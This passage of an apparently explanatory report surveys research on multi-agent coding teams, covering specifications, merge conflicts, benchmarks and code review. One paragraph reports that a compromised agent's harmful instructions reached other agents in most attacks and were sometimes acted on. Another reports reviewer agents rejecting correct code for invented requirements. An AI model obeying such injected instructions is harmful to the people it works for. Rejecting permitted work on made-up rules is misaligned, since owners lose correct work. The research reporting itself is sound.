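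| Left out | Delivery. The checkout adds it. |
| Special cases | An empty basket gives 0 for both numbers, and the checkout must refuse payment. An unknown basket gives the error `BasketNotFound`. An unknown or expired discount code gives the error `InvalidCode`. |
| Examples | Two mugs at 800 cents: 1600, with 267 tax. The same mugs with a 10% code: 1440, with 240 tax. Three pens at 133 cents with the same code: 359, with 60 tax. |
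| Changes | After any change, the users must read the new version and rerun their tests before they finish. |

The name `amount_cents` shows the checkout coder the unit every time it uses the number. The pen example shows when to round, because rounding the price of each pen first would give 360 instead of 359. The tester can turn the examples directly into tests.

The call and the names of the results describe only the shape of the interface, and most of the other rows describe its behavior. Some evidence suggests that behavior is worth writing down. *Better Specifications, Better Code* (2026) gave a Qwen model programming tasks whose interfaces were already clear, then added descriptions of behavior. Each part of the description helped. With the complete description, the model solved 21.15% of the tasks at the first attempt, only slightly more than the 20.26% it solved with one part alone.

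### What happens when the detail disappears

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *The Specification Gap*, measured the effect of detail in the specification by removing it step by step. Each of the 51 tasks was to write a Python class, a set of functions that share stored data. One class stored student records and had functions to add a student, record a score and find the best student. Two agents running Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote half of the functions without seeing the other's work, and a program pasted the halves together. For comparison, a single agent wrote the whole class. The table shows the average share of tests passed.

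| What the specification contained | One agent | Two agents | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions, including how to store the data, with worked examples | 88.6% | 58.2% | 30.4 |
| The same descriptions without the examples | 77.8% | 43.0% | 34.8 |
| Simplified descriptions that didn't say how to store the data | 66.0% | 36.5% | 29.5 |
| Only the names of the functions and their inputs | 55.8% | 24.6% | 31.3 |

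Removing detail from the specification hurt the single agent and the pair by similar amounts, so even the fullest version didn't close the gap between them. A repeat with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave similar results. Across both models, the gap ranged from about 25 to 39 points.

Chacón Sartori made disagreement likely in the experiment by telling one agent to store data in lists, which keep items in order, and the other to use dictionaries, which find each item by a key such as a name. In the student-records task, when the agents had only function names to work from, one created an empty list for the students, as instructed, and the other created an empty dictionary. The combined class passed none of its 31 tests.

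The single agent also had the advantage of seeing the constructor, the code that sets up the stored data. A second experiment therefore tested both the single agent and the pair with the constructor visible and with it hidden. Averaged over the four levels of detail, the single agent passed 72.3% of tests with the constructor and 61.1% without it, while the pair passed 56.6% and 41.2%. The pair did 16 to 20 percentage points worse even with the same access to the constructor as the single agent.

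Chacón Sartori attributes this remaining penalty to working independently, not to the instructions about lists and dictionaries. The experiment can't establish that, because the pair had those conflicting instructions in every condition, and two agents without them might have a much smaller penalty.

### Repairing the combined code

Chacón Sartori then tested whether a third agent could repair the damage by merging the two halves. On 53 tasks, two agents each wrote half of the code from function names alone and passed their halves to the merging agent. The merged code passed 52.7% of tests when the merging agent also had only the function names, and 88.9% when it had the full specification. A single agent that had the full specification from the start scored about the same, at 88.3%.

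Some merging agents also received a conflict report, a list of places where the two halves stored data differently. For agents with only the function names, the result stayed at 52.7% when the report was added. For agents with the full specification, the report lowered the result to 82.3%. The report can show that one half uses a list and the other a dictionary, but not which one the tests require. In the student-records task, the merging agent passed 14 of 31 tests with only the function names, 2 with the function names and the report, and 30 with the full specification and no report.

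The recovery to 89% may not reflect successful teamwork, because a merging agent with the full specification has everything it needs to write the class itself. Its results in both conditions are close to those of a single agent with the same specification (52.7% against 55.8%, and 88.9% against 88.3%). It may have redone the work, in which case the owner paid for three agents to get a result that one could have produced. The merging agent couldn't do that on a project too large for one context, so the coders themselves need the full specification and the shared data structures before they start. In the second experiment, that combination gave the pair its best result, 70.8%.

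### From the plan to the code

A complete requirement can still lose detail when a planner turns it into instructions for a coder. Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap*, studied this in three teams, including MetaGPT, running on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o or DeepSeek-Coder-V2. They had GPT-4o reword the task descriptions by rephrasing, adding, splitting or joining sentences. The team's planner then wrote a new plan from the reworded task. A manual check of 500 rewordings found that 99.2% kept the original meaning.

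Lyu and colleagues reworded problems that a team of agents could solve, and counted a reworded version as a failure only if all ten attempts at it failed. After rewording, the teams failed on between 7.9% and 83.3% of the problems, depending on the team, model and problem set. These figures are close to the worst case, because the search for rewordings kept the ones that did damage and reworded them further. Ordinary differences in phrasing would probably cause fewer failures.

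Two developers then examined a sample of 150 failures. In 75.3% of them, the plan was logically correct but the coder implemented it wrongly. The plan was wrong in 15.3%, and the remaining tasks were ambiguous. The most common problem was a term that the plan didn't explain. One task asked for a function to "remove all duplicates" from a list, meaning that any number appearing more than once should be removed entirely. The planner repeated the phrase, and the coder kept one copy of each number. Coders also missed special cases and conditions, misread complicated steps, and misunderstood phrases such as "at least as much as".

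The repair had the team try two new wordings of each task as well as the one it had received, and it added a monitor agent between the planner and the coder. The monitor explained the plan's important terms, quantities and conditions and added three special cases. After the coder finished, the monitor compared the code with the expanded plan and could ask for one revision. The repaired teams solved 40.0% to 88.9% of the problems they had failed, depending on the team, model and problem set. The full repair added about three seconds per attempt.

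The repair may have succeeded partly because it tried new wordings, since unlucky wordings had caused the failures. Lyu and colleagues also didn't give the reworded tasks to a single agent, so some of the failures may have little to do with teamwork. The models are now old, and GPT-4o usually lost fewer problems than GPT-3.5. The monitor's questions are still useful, and an owner could put them in the planner's instructions. Lyu and colleagues chose a separate agent because it is easier to add to existing systems and because they expect an agent with one narrow job to be more reliable. Their tests of the repair's parts don't include a planner with the same instructions, so the second reason remains unproven.

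### Keeping the agreement current

Agents often discover during the work that an interface has to change. *AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that handles such changes in software. Its agents can't send each other free-form messages. Instead, they record useful findings and write a contract for each module, which lists its functions, their inputs and the form of their results. The harness creates placeholder functions from the contract, so the checkout coder could start before the basket coder finished. It also rejects finished code that clearly contradicts its contract.

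This check covers only the structure of the code. It could detect that `amount_cents` was missing from the basket's result, but not that the field contained euros instead of cents. The calculation rules and examples in the shop's interface would still need tests.

Averaged over five models and three benchmarks, teams of three workers using this system passed 52.1% of the tests, compared with 47.1% for single agents and about 41% for teams that exchanged ordinary messages. Teams using the system consumed 46% more tokens than single agents. With Claude Opus 4.8, they scored slightly lower than a single agent on one benchmark (70% against 71%) and slightly higher on another (68% against 65%). In a separate test, a single agent did best on the easiest tasks.

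In 62% of tasks on one benchmark, agents running Claude Opus 4.6 changed an interface that other agents depended on. When this happens, the harness blocks every agent registered as a user of the changed part from finishing until it has read the new contract. The agent still has to update its own code. Without such a harness, an owner can get part of the benefit from the "Users" and "Changes" rows of the shop's interface, as long as the lead agent checks before integration that each user has read the latest version.

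## Running agents in parallel on the same code

Even a careful division of work leaves some code that two agents need to change. For example, adding discount codes to the web shop and adding a new tax rule both require changes to the function that calculates the basket's total. Two agents can do these jobs at the same time, but someone then has to combine their changes, and the combined code can fail even if each change worked on its own.

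### What a merge checks

Agents that edit the same folder can disturb each other's tests, so owners usually give each agent its own working copy. This can be a clone (a full copy of the repository), a worktree (an extra folder that shares the repository's history) or a container (an isolated environment with its own files and programs). When Anthropic had a group of agents build a C compiler, each agent had its own container and clone, and claimed a task by adding a file to a shared list, according to teaching slides from UT Austin. Claiming stops two agents from doing the same task, but agents with different tasks can still edit the same function.

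When the agents finish, a merge tool such as Git reports a conflict wherever both changed the same lines differently. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) calls this a textual conflict and distinguishes it from two kinds that Git can't detect. In a build conflict, the text merges but the program doesn't compile. For example, one agent adds a required input to the basket function while the other writes a new call to that function without the input. In a semantic conflict, the program runs but does the wrong thing. If one agent adds tax to the product prices and the other adds it at the checkout, customers pay it twice.

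Textual conflicts alone are common. *AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) simulated merging 107,026 pull requests by coding agents into their target projects and found conflicts in 27.7% of them. The rate was about 10% for pull requests changing around two lines and nearly 30% for those changing around 25. The sample excludes pull requests that the projects had already accepted, so the rate for all agent work is probably lower.

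Xu and colleagues merged pairs of agent pull requests that were open at the same time, taking one pair from each project. Pairs from the same product, such as two from Codex, conflicted in 19.8% of cases, and pairs from different products in 41.7%. The two groups came from different projects, so the mix of products may not be the cause of the difference. In about 42% of the conflicts, one agent had deleted a file that the other had edited, or both had created the same file with different contents.

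None of these figures include build or semantic conflicts, which require running the code to detect. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) studied agents that receive no updates from each other while they work. Mediratta and colleagues report that two such agents working on Django, a Python web framework, interfered with each other in most tasks.

### Two agents, two compatible features

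*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tested whether agents can avoid such problems by talking to each other. Its 652 tasks are drawn from 12 open-source libraries in Python, TypeScript, Go and Rust. Each task involves adding two features to the same version of a library. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, and affect overlapping code. Experienced programmers wrote a joint solution for each group of features and checked that it passed all the tests, so every task is possible.

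Each agent gets one feature and works in its own container. It can't see the other agent's code or feature description, but it can send messages at any time. The harness adds each message to the recipient's context at the recipient's next step. The agents are told in their instructions that software will merge the two branches at the end.

That software first tries a standard merge. If the result doesn't pass the tests, it tries keeping both sides of every conflict. If that also fails, it uses a small model trained to resolve trivial conflicts, such as differences in indentation. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent builds both features by itself.

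| Model | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6% | 5% |

Khatua and colleagues summarise the results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a 25% success rate for pairs, about half the single-agent rate. The table uses their counts of solved tasks, by which pairs did slightly better, solving 58% as many tasks as a single agent with GPT-5 and 55% as many with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

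In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent also brought an extra feature, some of this fall is expected because more features have to pass. A pair's success rate of 68.6% corresponds to about 83% per feature. At that rate, three independent features would all pass 57% of the time, and four 47%. The measured rates are lower, which suggests that coordination also got harder. But 46 tasks is a small sample, and pairs succeeded on them much more often than on the full benchmark.

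### Why messages didn't raise success

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. Average success across the five models was 17.1% with the message tool and 17.6% when Khatua and colleagues removed it.

The messages did prevent merge conflicts. With GPT-5, the standard merge alone produced working code for 20.4% of tasks when the agents could exchange messages, and for 13.9% when they couldn't. After the other two merging steps, both figures rose to 27.9%. Apparently, the merging software could have resolved the conflicts that GPT-5's messages prevented.

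Khatua and colleagues explain that the agents agreed on where to edit but not on what to build. In one task, two agents each had to add an option to the same function definition in Jinja, a library for web page templates. The function sorts items into groups. The first agent's option treated "CA" and "ca" as different groups, and the second agent's option reversed the order. The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. The first agent's option should have been off by default. The second agent also included that option in its own patch and reported that it was on by default, and neither agent noticed the mismatch.

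Pairs that started with a plan in the first message had a conflict in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for other pairs. This difference appeared in seven of eight difficulty groups, so easier tasks probably don't explain it. But the agents chose whether to plan, so the plan may not have caused the difference. Pairs without conflicts also mentioned more line numbers and file names, but a plan that only lists line numbers leaves out the kind of information that was missing in the Jinja task.

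To find out why pairs failed, Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and sorted them by cause:

- **Expectation (42%).** One agent had explained what it was doing, but the other carried on as if it hadn't.
- **Commitment (32%).** An agent didn't do what it had promised, and its partner couldn't check because it couldn't see the code.
- **Communication (26%).** The agents didn't exchange the information they needed, for example because one left a direct question unanswered.

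In one run, an agent was writing a pattern to recognise a type of identifier enclosed in curly braces. It warned its partner that adding the same pattern would cause a merge conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including that pattern, and did so. The merged code kept the partner's version, which left out the braces, and the tests failed. Hao Zhu, one of the lead researchers, had expected models that write good English to coordinate more closely, according to Stanford HAI.

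Khatua and colleagues got only small improvements from rewriting the agents' instructions, and they conclude that models need training in cooperation. But unlike most software teams, the agents in their experiment never saw the merged code, so they couldn't test or repair it.

### The rerun with an agent that merges

In May 2026, the CooperBench project filled this gap by publishing a rerun with GPT-5.5. The results page lists no author, but the full run records are in the project's account on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

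The rerun compared a single agent with two kinds of agent pairs. In the first, the agents shared a Git repository and could fetch each other's work. In the second, a lead and a member each built one feature, using a shared task list and a scratchpad for notes. The lead then combined the features and tested the result.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Success rate | Rate if missing tasks count as failures | Median time |
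|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 362 of 652 | 56% | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Pair sharing Git | 329 of 645 | 51% | 50% | 3 min 26 s |
| Lead and member | 390 of 636 | 61% | 60% | 4 min 23 s |
| Lead and member, without the protocol | 403 of 651 | 62% | 62% | 4 min 6 s |

The totals differ because some arrangements are missing results for some of the 652 tasks. Counting the missing tasks as failures doesn't change the order, but it reduces the full team's advantage over a single agent from about six points to four. Chance could explain some of the remaining advantage. The team may also have won partly by using more tokens, but there are no token counts to check this.

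Switching to a newer model didn't by itself close the gap between a single agent and pairs that exchanged messages but didn't share code. CooperBench (2026) reports that, on a subset of 50 tasks, these pairs solved 27%, compared with 51% for a single agent. Pairs that shared a repository solved 56% of the same subset, but their lead over the single agent is too small to trust on 50 tasks, and they did worse than it on the full benchmark.

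The project used the same subset to test what each part of the team's set-up contributed:

| Team set-up | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Everything on | 31 of 50 |
| No scratchpad | 15 of 46 |
| No task list | 20 of 48 |
| No dedicated tool connection | 30 of 50 |
| No automatic refresh | 30 of 50 |
| No protocol | 35 of 50 |

The losses without the scratchpad or the task list are large enough to take seriously. Under the protocol, a set of coordination rules, the lead spent turns getting the member to mark its tasks as done. Dropping the protocol made almost no difference to success on the full benchmark and saved 17 seconds per task. Adding a task list to pairs without a lead didn't help either. They solved 24 of 50 tasks with it and 28 without it.

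The member typically finished coding after 2 minutes and 12 seconds, and the lead then took just as long to combine the features and test them. CooperBench found that teams whose work merged without a conflict were as fast as a single agent, but about 80% of teams had a conflict. The number of messages predicted these conflicts no better than guessing. Even pairs without a lead finished only 24 seconds sooner than a single agent, and busier computers had slightly slowed the single agent.

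Many of the remaining failures would be easy to detect. In 87% of the full team's failures, no tests ran, because the final patch couldn't be applied or the program failed to load. The same was true of 72% of the failures by pairs sharing Git. In 32% of tasks, the agents in those pairs ended up with identical patches. Each had fetched the other's work, and they had settled on a version with only one of the two features.

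Agents may do better taking turns when two features are closely connected. CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) found that, on 14 such tasks, every design in which agents worked at the same time did worse than those in which each agent built on the previous one's finished work.

### Agents working for different people

A larger experiment by Mediratta and colleagues also favors taking turns. In their benchmark, ParallACT, two developers each give a request to their own agent. The requests affect the same code, but by default neither agent is told about the other. The benchmark contains 155 pairs of requests from 11 open-source projects.

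Mediratta and colleagues call 70 of the pairs complementary, meaning that the two pieces of code have to work together. For example, one agent writes a lookup function, and the other writes code that uses the result. If the function returns a list but the other code is written for a dictionary, the two pieces merge without a conflict and then fail.

The other 85 pairs are called contradictory, although a single program can satisfy both requests in a pair. In one pair, both requests change a function that checks whether a name is valid. One tightens the rules, and the other adds an option to accept names with dots. Each agent can write a correct solution, but simply merging the two solutions doesn't work. Mediratta and colleagues selected pairs that clash in this way, so the results don't show how often such clashes occur in ordinary projects.

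The table shows results for Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs. Cost is calculated with the price-weighted token formula from the discussion of coordination costs and is relative to a single agent's cost on the contradictory pairs.

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |
| A lead with two subagents | 58% | 77% | 1.58 |
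| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% | 1.18 |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
| Two at once, each told the other exists | 26% | 60% | 1.14 |
| Two at once, with messages | 20% | 63% | 1.42 |
| Two at once, with messages and both requests | 56% | 83% | 2.74 |

The small differences between the parallel arrangements could be chance, but the gap between working in parallel and taking turns on the contradictory pairs is too large for that. Six combinations of open-weight models and coding tools showed the same pattern. On average, they solved 60% of contradictory pairs with one agent, 60% by taking turns and 19% in parallel without contact. Giving each agent a second turn raised the cost without improving the results, but when the open-weight agents took their turns in the opposite order, success on contradictory pairs fell to 46%.

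Agents working in parallel can each pass their own tests and still produce code that fails when combined. When the parallel agents running Claude Opus 4.8 could use the tests for their own requests, each agent's code passed those tests 98% of the time, but the combined code passed only 38% of the time. A single agent with both sets of tests reached 98%. Using a model to repair merge conflicts raised the success rate of agents unaware of each other only from 14% to 16%.

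### Agreements that agents don't follow

The messages in this experiment were better than those in CooperBench. Most conversations were about the code that both agents needed, and the agents reached a concrete agreement in 59% of the contradictory cases. But 61% of the runs with an agreement had a merge conflict, often because both agents implemented the agreed design by editing the same function and produced slightly different versions of it.

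Agents also read many messages too late or not at all. The recipient read only about a fifth of messages before making its first edit and never read about a third. Agents had to run a command to check for messages, and they did so mainly at the start and end of their work. Automatic delivery should help, but it isn't enough. CooperBench delivered messages automatically, and the messages still didn't raise the success rate.

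Agents did much better when each also saw the other's request. In 85% of these contradictory conversations, they decided which of them would own the disputed code. Runs with an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without one. Choosing an owner may not explain the whole difference, since agents may find it easier to choose one when the task is simpler. In 15% of the conversations, one agent did both jobs and the other withdrew, which costs more than using a single agent from the start.

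Mediratta and colleagues object that taking turns would be impractical in a company where hundreds of developers run agents on the same code. Collecting every request in one place would be impractical there too. Both are practical for an owner with four agents, who can compare the requests before any work starts.

### Replacing messages with records

The Artifact-Exclusive Communication Protocol replaces messages between agents with structured records. Xue and colleagues designed it after examining agent teams that used ordinary messages. Those teams used 26.8% of their tokens exploring code that another agent had already explored, and 22.2% on rework caused by incompatible decisions.

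Besides contracts, the protocol has records for findings. Suppose the basket coder discovers that the shop's customer lookup returns nothing for guests. A message about this might reach the checkout coder long before it needs the information. Under the protocol, the basket coder records the finding with the file it concerns, and the harness shows the finding to any agent that opens that file. A finding can include a short test, and the harness rejects the finding if the test proves it wrong.

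In runs with Claude Opus 4.6, the harness rejected 14% of the findings that agents tried to record. A model that reviewed the runs judged that agents used 36% of the findings they received. Findings that had passed a test made up 71% of those delivered but 88% of those used, which suggests that adding a test is worthwhile.

The comparison described earlier also included teams whose agents worked in separate copies while a manager combined and tested their code. All the teams followed the same plan to build a program from a written description. The table adds the managed teams' average score:

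| Arrangement | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Shared folder and free-form messages | 41% |
| One agent | 47% |
| Separate copies, with a manager that tests each merge | 48% |
| Shared folder and the protocol | 52% |

Agents with separate working copies and tested merges did better than agents with a shared folder and free-form messages, but hardly better than a single agent. Teams using the protocol were 25% faster than teams with a manager.

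Xue and colleagues argue that a larger budget wouldn't have helped the single agent, because it nearly always stopped by itself before reaching its limit. But they didn't test a second attempt by the single agent, which an owner could fund with the extra amount that the protocol's teams cost.

The protocol's automatic check would have missed the mistake in the Jinja task. It compares the names and order of a function's inputs but not their default values, so an option that is wrongly on by default would pass. It also gives no result for any property it can't determine without running the code.

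In a separate test on 104 tasks, the lead could choose how many coding agents to use. It chose one agent for 39 tasks, including all 26 that the benchmark classed as easy. Compared with always using three agents, letting the lead choose cut the average time by 19% and left the average score unchanged.

Removing messages also made it harder for a compromised agent to mislead the others. With free-form messages, harmful instructions reached another agent in 19 of 20 attacks, and that agent acted on them in eight. Under the protocol, no harmful instructions reached another agent. But the attacks relied on messages, so the result doesn't show that agents are safe from instructions hidden in records or code.

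### Working practices

For the web shop's discount codes and new tax rule, the evidence favors having one agent do both jobs. The next best choice is to have two agents work in turn, with the second starting from the first one's tested code. Parallel work suits jobs that rarely touch the same code and are long enough to justify the time spent merging.

If the two changes have to happen at the same time, the following practices should help:

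- **Share both requests before anyone edits.** Each agent gets its own working copy but reads both requests. The agents then write a short plan in a shared file.
- **Give the disputed code one owner.** If the discount agent owns the basket function, the tax agent asks it for changes instead of editing the function itself.
- **Agree on behavior as well as location.** The plan needs the kind of detail in the shop's written interface, plus any default values. A list of line numbers is not enough.
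- **Have one agent merge and test everything.** This agent needs both requests and the tests for both features. Since larger changes conflict more often, it should merge finished pieces as they arrive.
- **Test the final version in a clean copy.** The merging agent checks that the program starts, that both features are still there and that they work together. For the shop, one test should apply a discount to a basket with tax.

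The owner should also record how long merging takes after the last coder has finished. If merging regularly takes as long as the coding did, having the agents take turns would probably be just as fast, with less risk of losing a feature.

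## Checking work before another agent builds on it

Testing the finished web shop reveals a mistake only after other agents have built on it. A check at the hand-off could catch the mistake earlier, which would raise the chance of repair used in the calculation of how errors compound.

### What a check needs

To stop a mistake from spreading, a check has to run before the next agent starts, use evidence that the author of the work didn't produce, and be able to reject the work.

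Many checks lack independent evidence. A coder that misreads the specification will probably repeat the mistake in its tests. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewing agent without a specification has a similar problem, because it can only compare the code with itself. The short contexts that seem to have helped BOAD's teams also limit checking, since an agent that receives only the line to edit can't check the search that found it.

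A reviewer's power to reject work can also fail in practice. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system in which one company's model reviews the work of another's. The system trusts a review only if it can show that the reviewer received all the material, gave a usable answer and was independent. In one test, the reviewing program ended with an error but still left a well-formed verdict. When this happens, a team should treat the work as unapproved.

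| Check | Evidence it adds | Mistakes it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Running tests | What the code actually does | Anything the tests don't cover, and misreadings the test's author shares |
| Type and interface checks | The agreed names, inputs and kinds of data | Wrong values of the right kind, such as euros instead of cents |
| Review by another agent | A second reading of the code | Faults that depend on code outside the change, or that a misleading comment hides |
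| Voting among independent attempts | How often separate attempts agree | Mistakes that most attempts share |
| Review by a person | Knowledge of what the owner wants | Subtle faults in long, plausible code |

### Whether agent code makes a worse foundation

Two experiments from 2026 compared agents building on agent-written code with agents building on human code. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) built its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, from 100 sequences of three changes in the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents attempted each later change twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from their own earlier code. With five coding systems and two models, this gave 1,996 pairs of runs. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer new tasks when they started from their own code. When the tests for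 earlier changes also had to pass, success fell from 33.6% to 19.6%.

Pan and colleagues trace the loss to code that was already broken. In 68% of runs, the agent's starting code failed tests for an earlier change, and only 1.9% of those runs ended with every test passing. When the starting code passed all earlier tests and hadn't already solved the next task, agents did about as well as when they started from the developers' code (2.7 points better, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 6.1). Cuadron and Gupta had found much the same in their longer chains.

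The types of failure suggest which checks would have helped. In 28% of the broken cases, the agent had produced no valid change, which is easy to detect. Another 26% involved missing names or mismatched inputs. A type or interface check can find these if the specification defines the names, but some of the hidden tests used names the developers had chosen. In 38%, the code ran but did the wrong thing, which only a test of its behavior would have exposed. The agents never saw the tests, so the experiment doesn't show how many failures they could have repaired.

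In the second experiment, agents were usually worse at fixing issues when they started from agent-written code than from human code, even though the agent-written code had passed the existing tests. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeThread, a framework that empties some of a project's functions and has an agent rewrite them. CodeThread keeps the agent's version only if it passes the existing tests and doesn't already fix the next issue. An agent then tries to fix that issue, starting from either the agent's version or the original human code. Across four models and four benchmarks, agents did worse with the agent's version in 12 of 16 comparisons. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro.

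Patel and colleagues looked for the cause in cases where only one of the two versions led to success. Measures of complexity in the agent's functions didn't predict the outcome. The clearest sign in the code was a change in how a function checked its inputs or handled errors, such as returning an empty value where the human version raised an error. Such a change multiplied the odds that only the human version led to success by 1.83. But a model that examined the failures linked only about a fifth of them to such changes.

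The explanation that agents inherit failing code therefore fits SWE-Maintain but not CodeThread. Several differences between the two studies could matter. CodeThread's follow-up issues were originally written about the human code, so they may describe that code better. Its models are also older. It has no equivalent of SWE-Maintain's first step, where both runs start from identical code and the difference between their results shows how much results vary by chance.

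Tests can also miss a difference that matters later. In one SWE-Maintain sequence, an agent had to make a scheduling library work under Python 3. The developer had defined two missing names for the whole module, while the agent changed only the places the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next one. Later code relied on those names, and 8 of 10 tests then failed on the agent's version.

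In response to both experiments, an owner can keep the tests from every earlier job and run them all before the next agent starts. The written interface should also cover invalid inputs. The web shop's interface specifies the error for an unknown basket, so a test should request such a basket and check for that error.

### How accurately agents review code

Reviewing agents are poor at deciding whether code is correct. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models each judge 2,180 implementations from their coding chains, half of which were wrong. Seven of the models, including all four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three, all from OpenAI, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. No model's rejection rate was more than 15 percentage points higher for wrong code than for correct code.

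Suppose one change in ten is wrong, and a strict reviewer rejects 65% of the wrong changes and 50% of the correct ones. Out of 100 changes, it rejects six or seven wrong ones and 45 correct ones, so about seven in eight rejections are mistaken. Each mistaken rejection sends an agent to repair working code, which may introduce a new fault.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) sorts the reasons models give for rejecting correct code: invented requirements, failure to handle extreme cases that the task doesn't mention, supposed slowness, and rounding or boundary errors that don't exist. In the web shop, a reviewer might reject the basket because it doesn't accept dollars, even though nobody asked for that.

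Agents do better when they only have to point out possible bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) tested reviewers on 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had identified. Claude Opus 5 named the bug in its first five comments in 71.9% of cases, at about $3 and ten minutes per review. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from five months earlier, did so in 47.7%. The benchmark doesn't count false alarms, so a high score doesn't mean a reviewer can be trusted to reject code.

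Other benchmarks give lower figures. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that review tools found about 40% of the issues in its tasks, which it drew from human reviews. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that the best systems they tested, which used older models such as GPT-5.2, detected about a third of known defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of them, although 78% of its comments were useful. An owner should therefore test a reviewer on code with known bugs instead of judging it by how sensible its comments sound.

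In the study by Yang and colleagues, reviewers opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of reviews but diagnosed the bug in 56.2%. They ran code in only 8% of their turns. They succeeded less often when the change was large or the bug wasn't visible in the changed lines. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the author's description both stated the intended behavior. An owner could give the reviewer the specification and code first, and share the author's description only after the reviewer has listed its findings, though nobody in these studies tested that order.

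Adding reviewers catches few extra bugs for the money. Three combined reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol found 2 to 5 percentage points more bugs than one review, at about three and a half times the cost. Combining reviews from three different models did no better. Asking a single GPT-5.6 Sol reviewer for a more complete list of findings caught 5 to 6 points more bugs at slightly lower cost, but the same request barely changed Claude Opus 5's results.

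### What a person adds

Yang and colleagues reported that people alone caught 50% of the bugs in their benchmark, and people combined with Claude Opus 5 caught 82.1%. The benchmark took half its bugs from human reviewers' comments and half from bugs found after merging, so the 50% reflects how the benchmark was built, not how good human reviewers are. The comparison by type of bug is more informative. People were better than agents at finding code that would be hard to maintain, but worse at finding severe bugs.

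*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that people end up approving agents' code without properly checking it, because the code looks right, the tests pass and real scrutiny takes too much effort. It proposes that an independent agent review the code and call in a person when agents are uncertain or a change exceeds a set level of risk. Relying on the agents' uncertainty is hard to justify while so many of them accept most wrong code. A fixed rule is safer, such as having a person review every change to prices or payments in the web shop, however confident the agents are.

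### Checking the plan as well as the code

A person may also help more by reviewing the plan. *SPOQ* (Carbowitz and Kumar, 2026) describes a system that checks work at two points. Before any coding, a model scores the plan on ten measures, such as whether the tasks cover every requirement. The average must reach 95 out of 100, with no score below 90. After an agent finishes a task, a model scores the code on ten other measures. The average must again reach 95, with no score below 80. Failed work goes back to a coder with up to 20 lines of instructions.

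Carbowitz and Kumar compared three versions of the process on four software projects:

| Version | Defects per task | Tests passed | Rounds of rework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing only after all the code was written | 0.34 | 91.25% | 3.75 |
| Check on the code | 0.29 | 95.00% | 1.75 |
| Checks on the plan and the code | 0.20 | 99.75% | 1.00 |

The full version also scheduled the work differently, so the plan check may not explain all of its advantage over the code check alone. In a separate experiment on the same projects, having a person review and refine the plan cut defects from 0.47 to 0.03 per task. The 0.47 came from the fully automatic system with both checks, and it is higher than the 0.34 that the version with neither check left in the first experiment. With only four projects and such large differences between experiments, the figures are weak evidence for either the checks or the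 human review. Carbowitz and Kumar also didn't test how reliably the models assign their scores.

In a comparison of plans, three of the four that Claude Code made in its usual way contained a circle of tasks that waited for each other, so none of them could start. SPOQ's plans had no circles. A short program can find these circles without using a model, so the check takes very little computing. Writing acceptance tests before the code, as one of the two best arrangements in MSEval did, also lets a program check the code against part of the specification at every later hand-off.

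### Voting on a million small steps

Voting checks an answer by comparing it with other attempts at the same step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, gives each agent the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the agent returns one move and the new position.

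MAKER collects answers for a step until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each attempt is right with probability p, and all wrong attempts give the same wrong answer, the correct answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

Without voting, an agent that makes one mistake in 1,000 moves has almost no chance of finishing the puzzle correctly. With a required lead of three votes (k = 3), the chance of choosing a wrong move falls to about one in a billion, and the whole run succeeds about 99.9% of the time. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly larger leads. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3 with a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and the run had no wrong moves.

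The formula assumes that errors are independent. In two test runs on the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times, but on the full puzzle some steps were much harder than others, and one needed 18 rounds. MAKER also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these often came from confused reasoning. Discarding them reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

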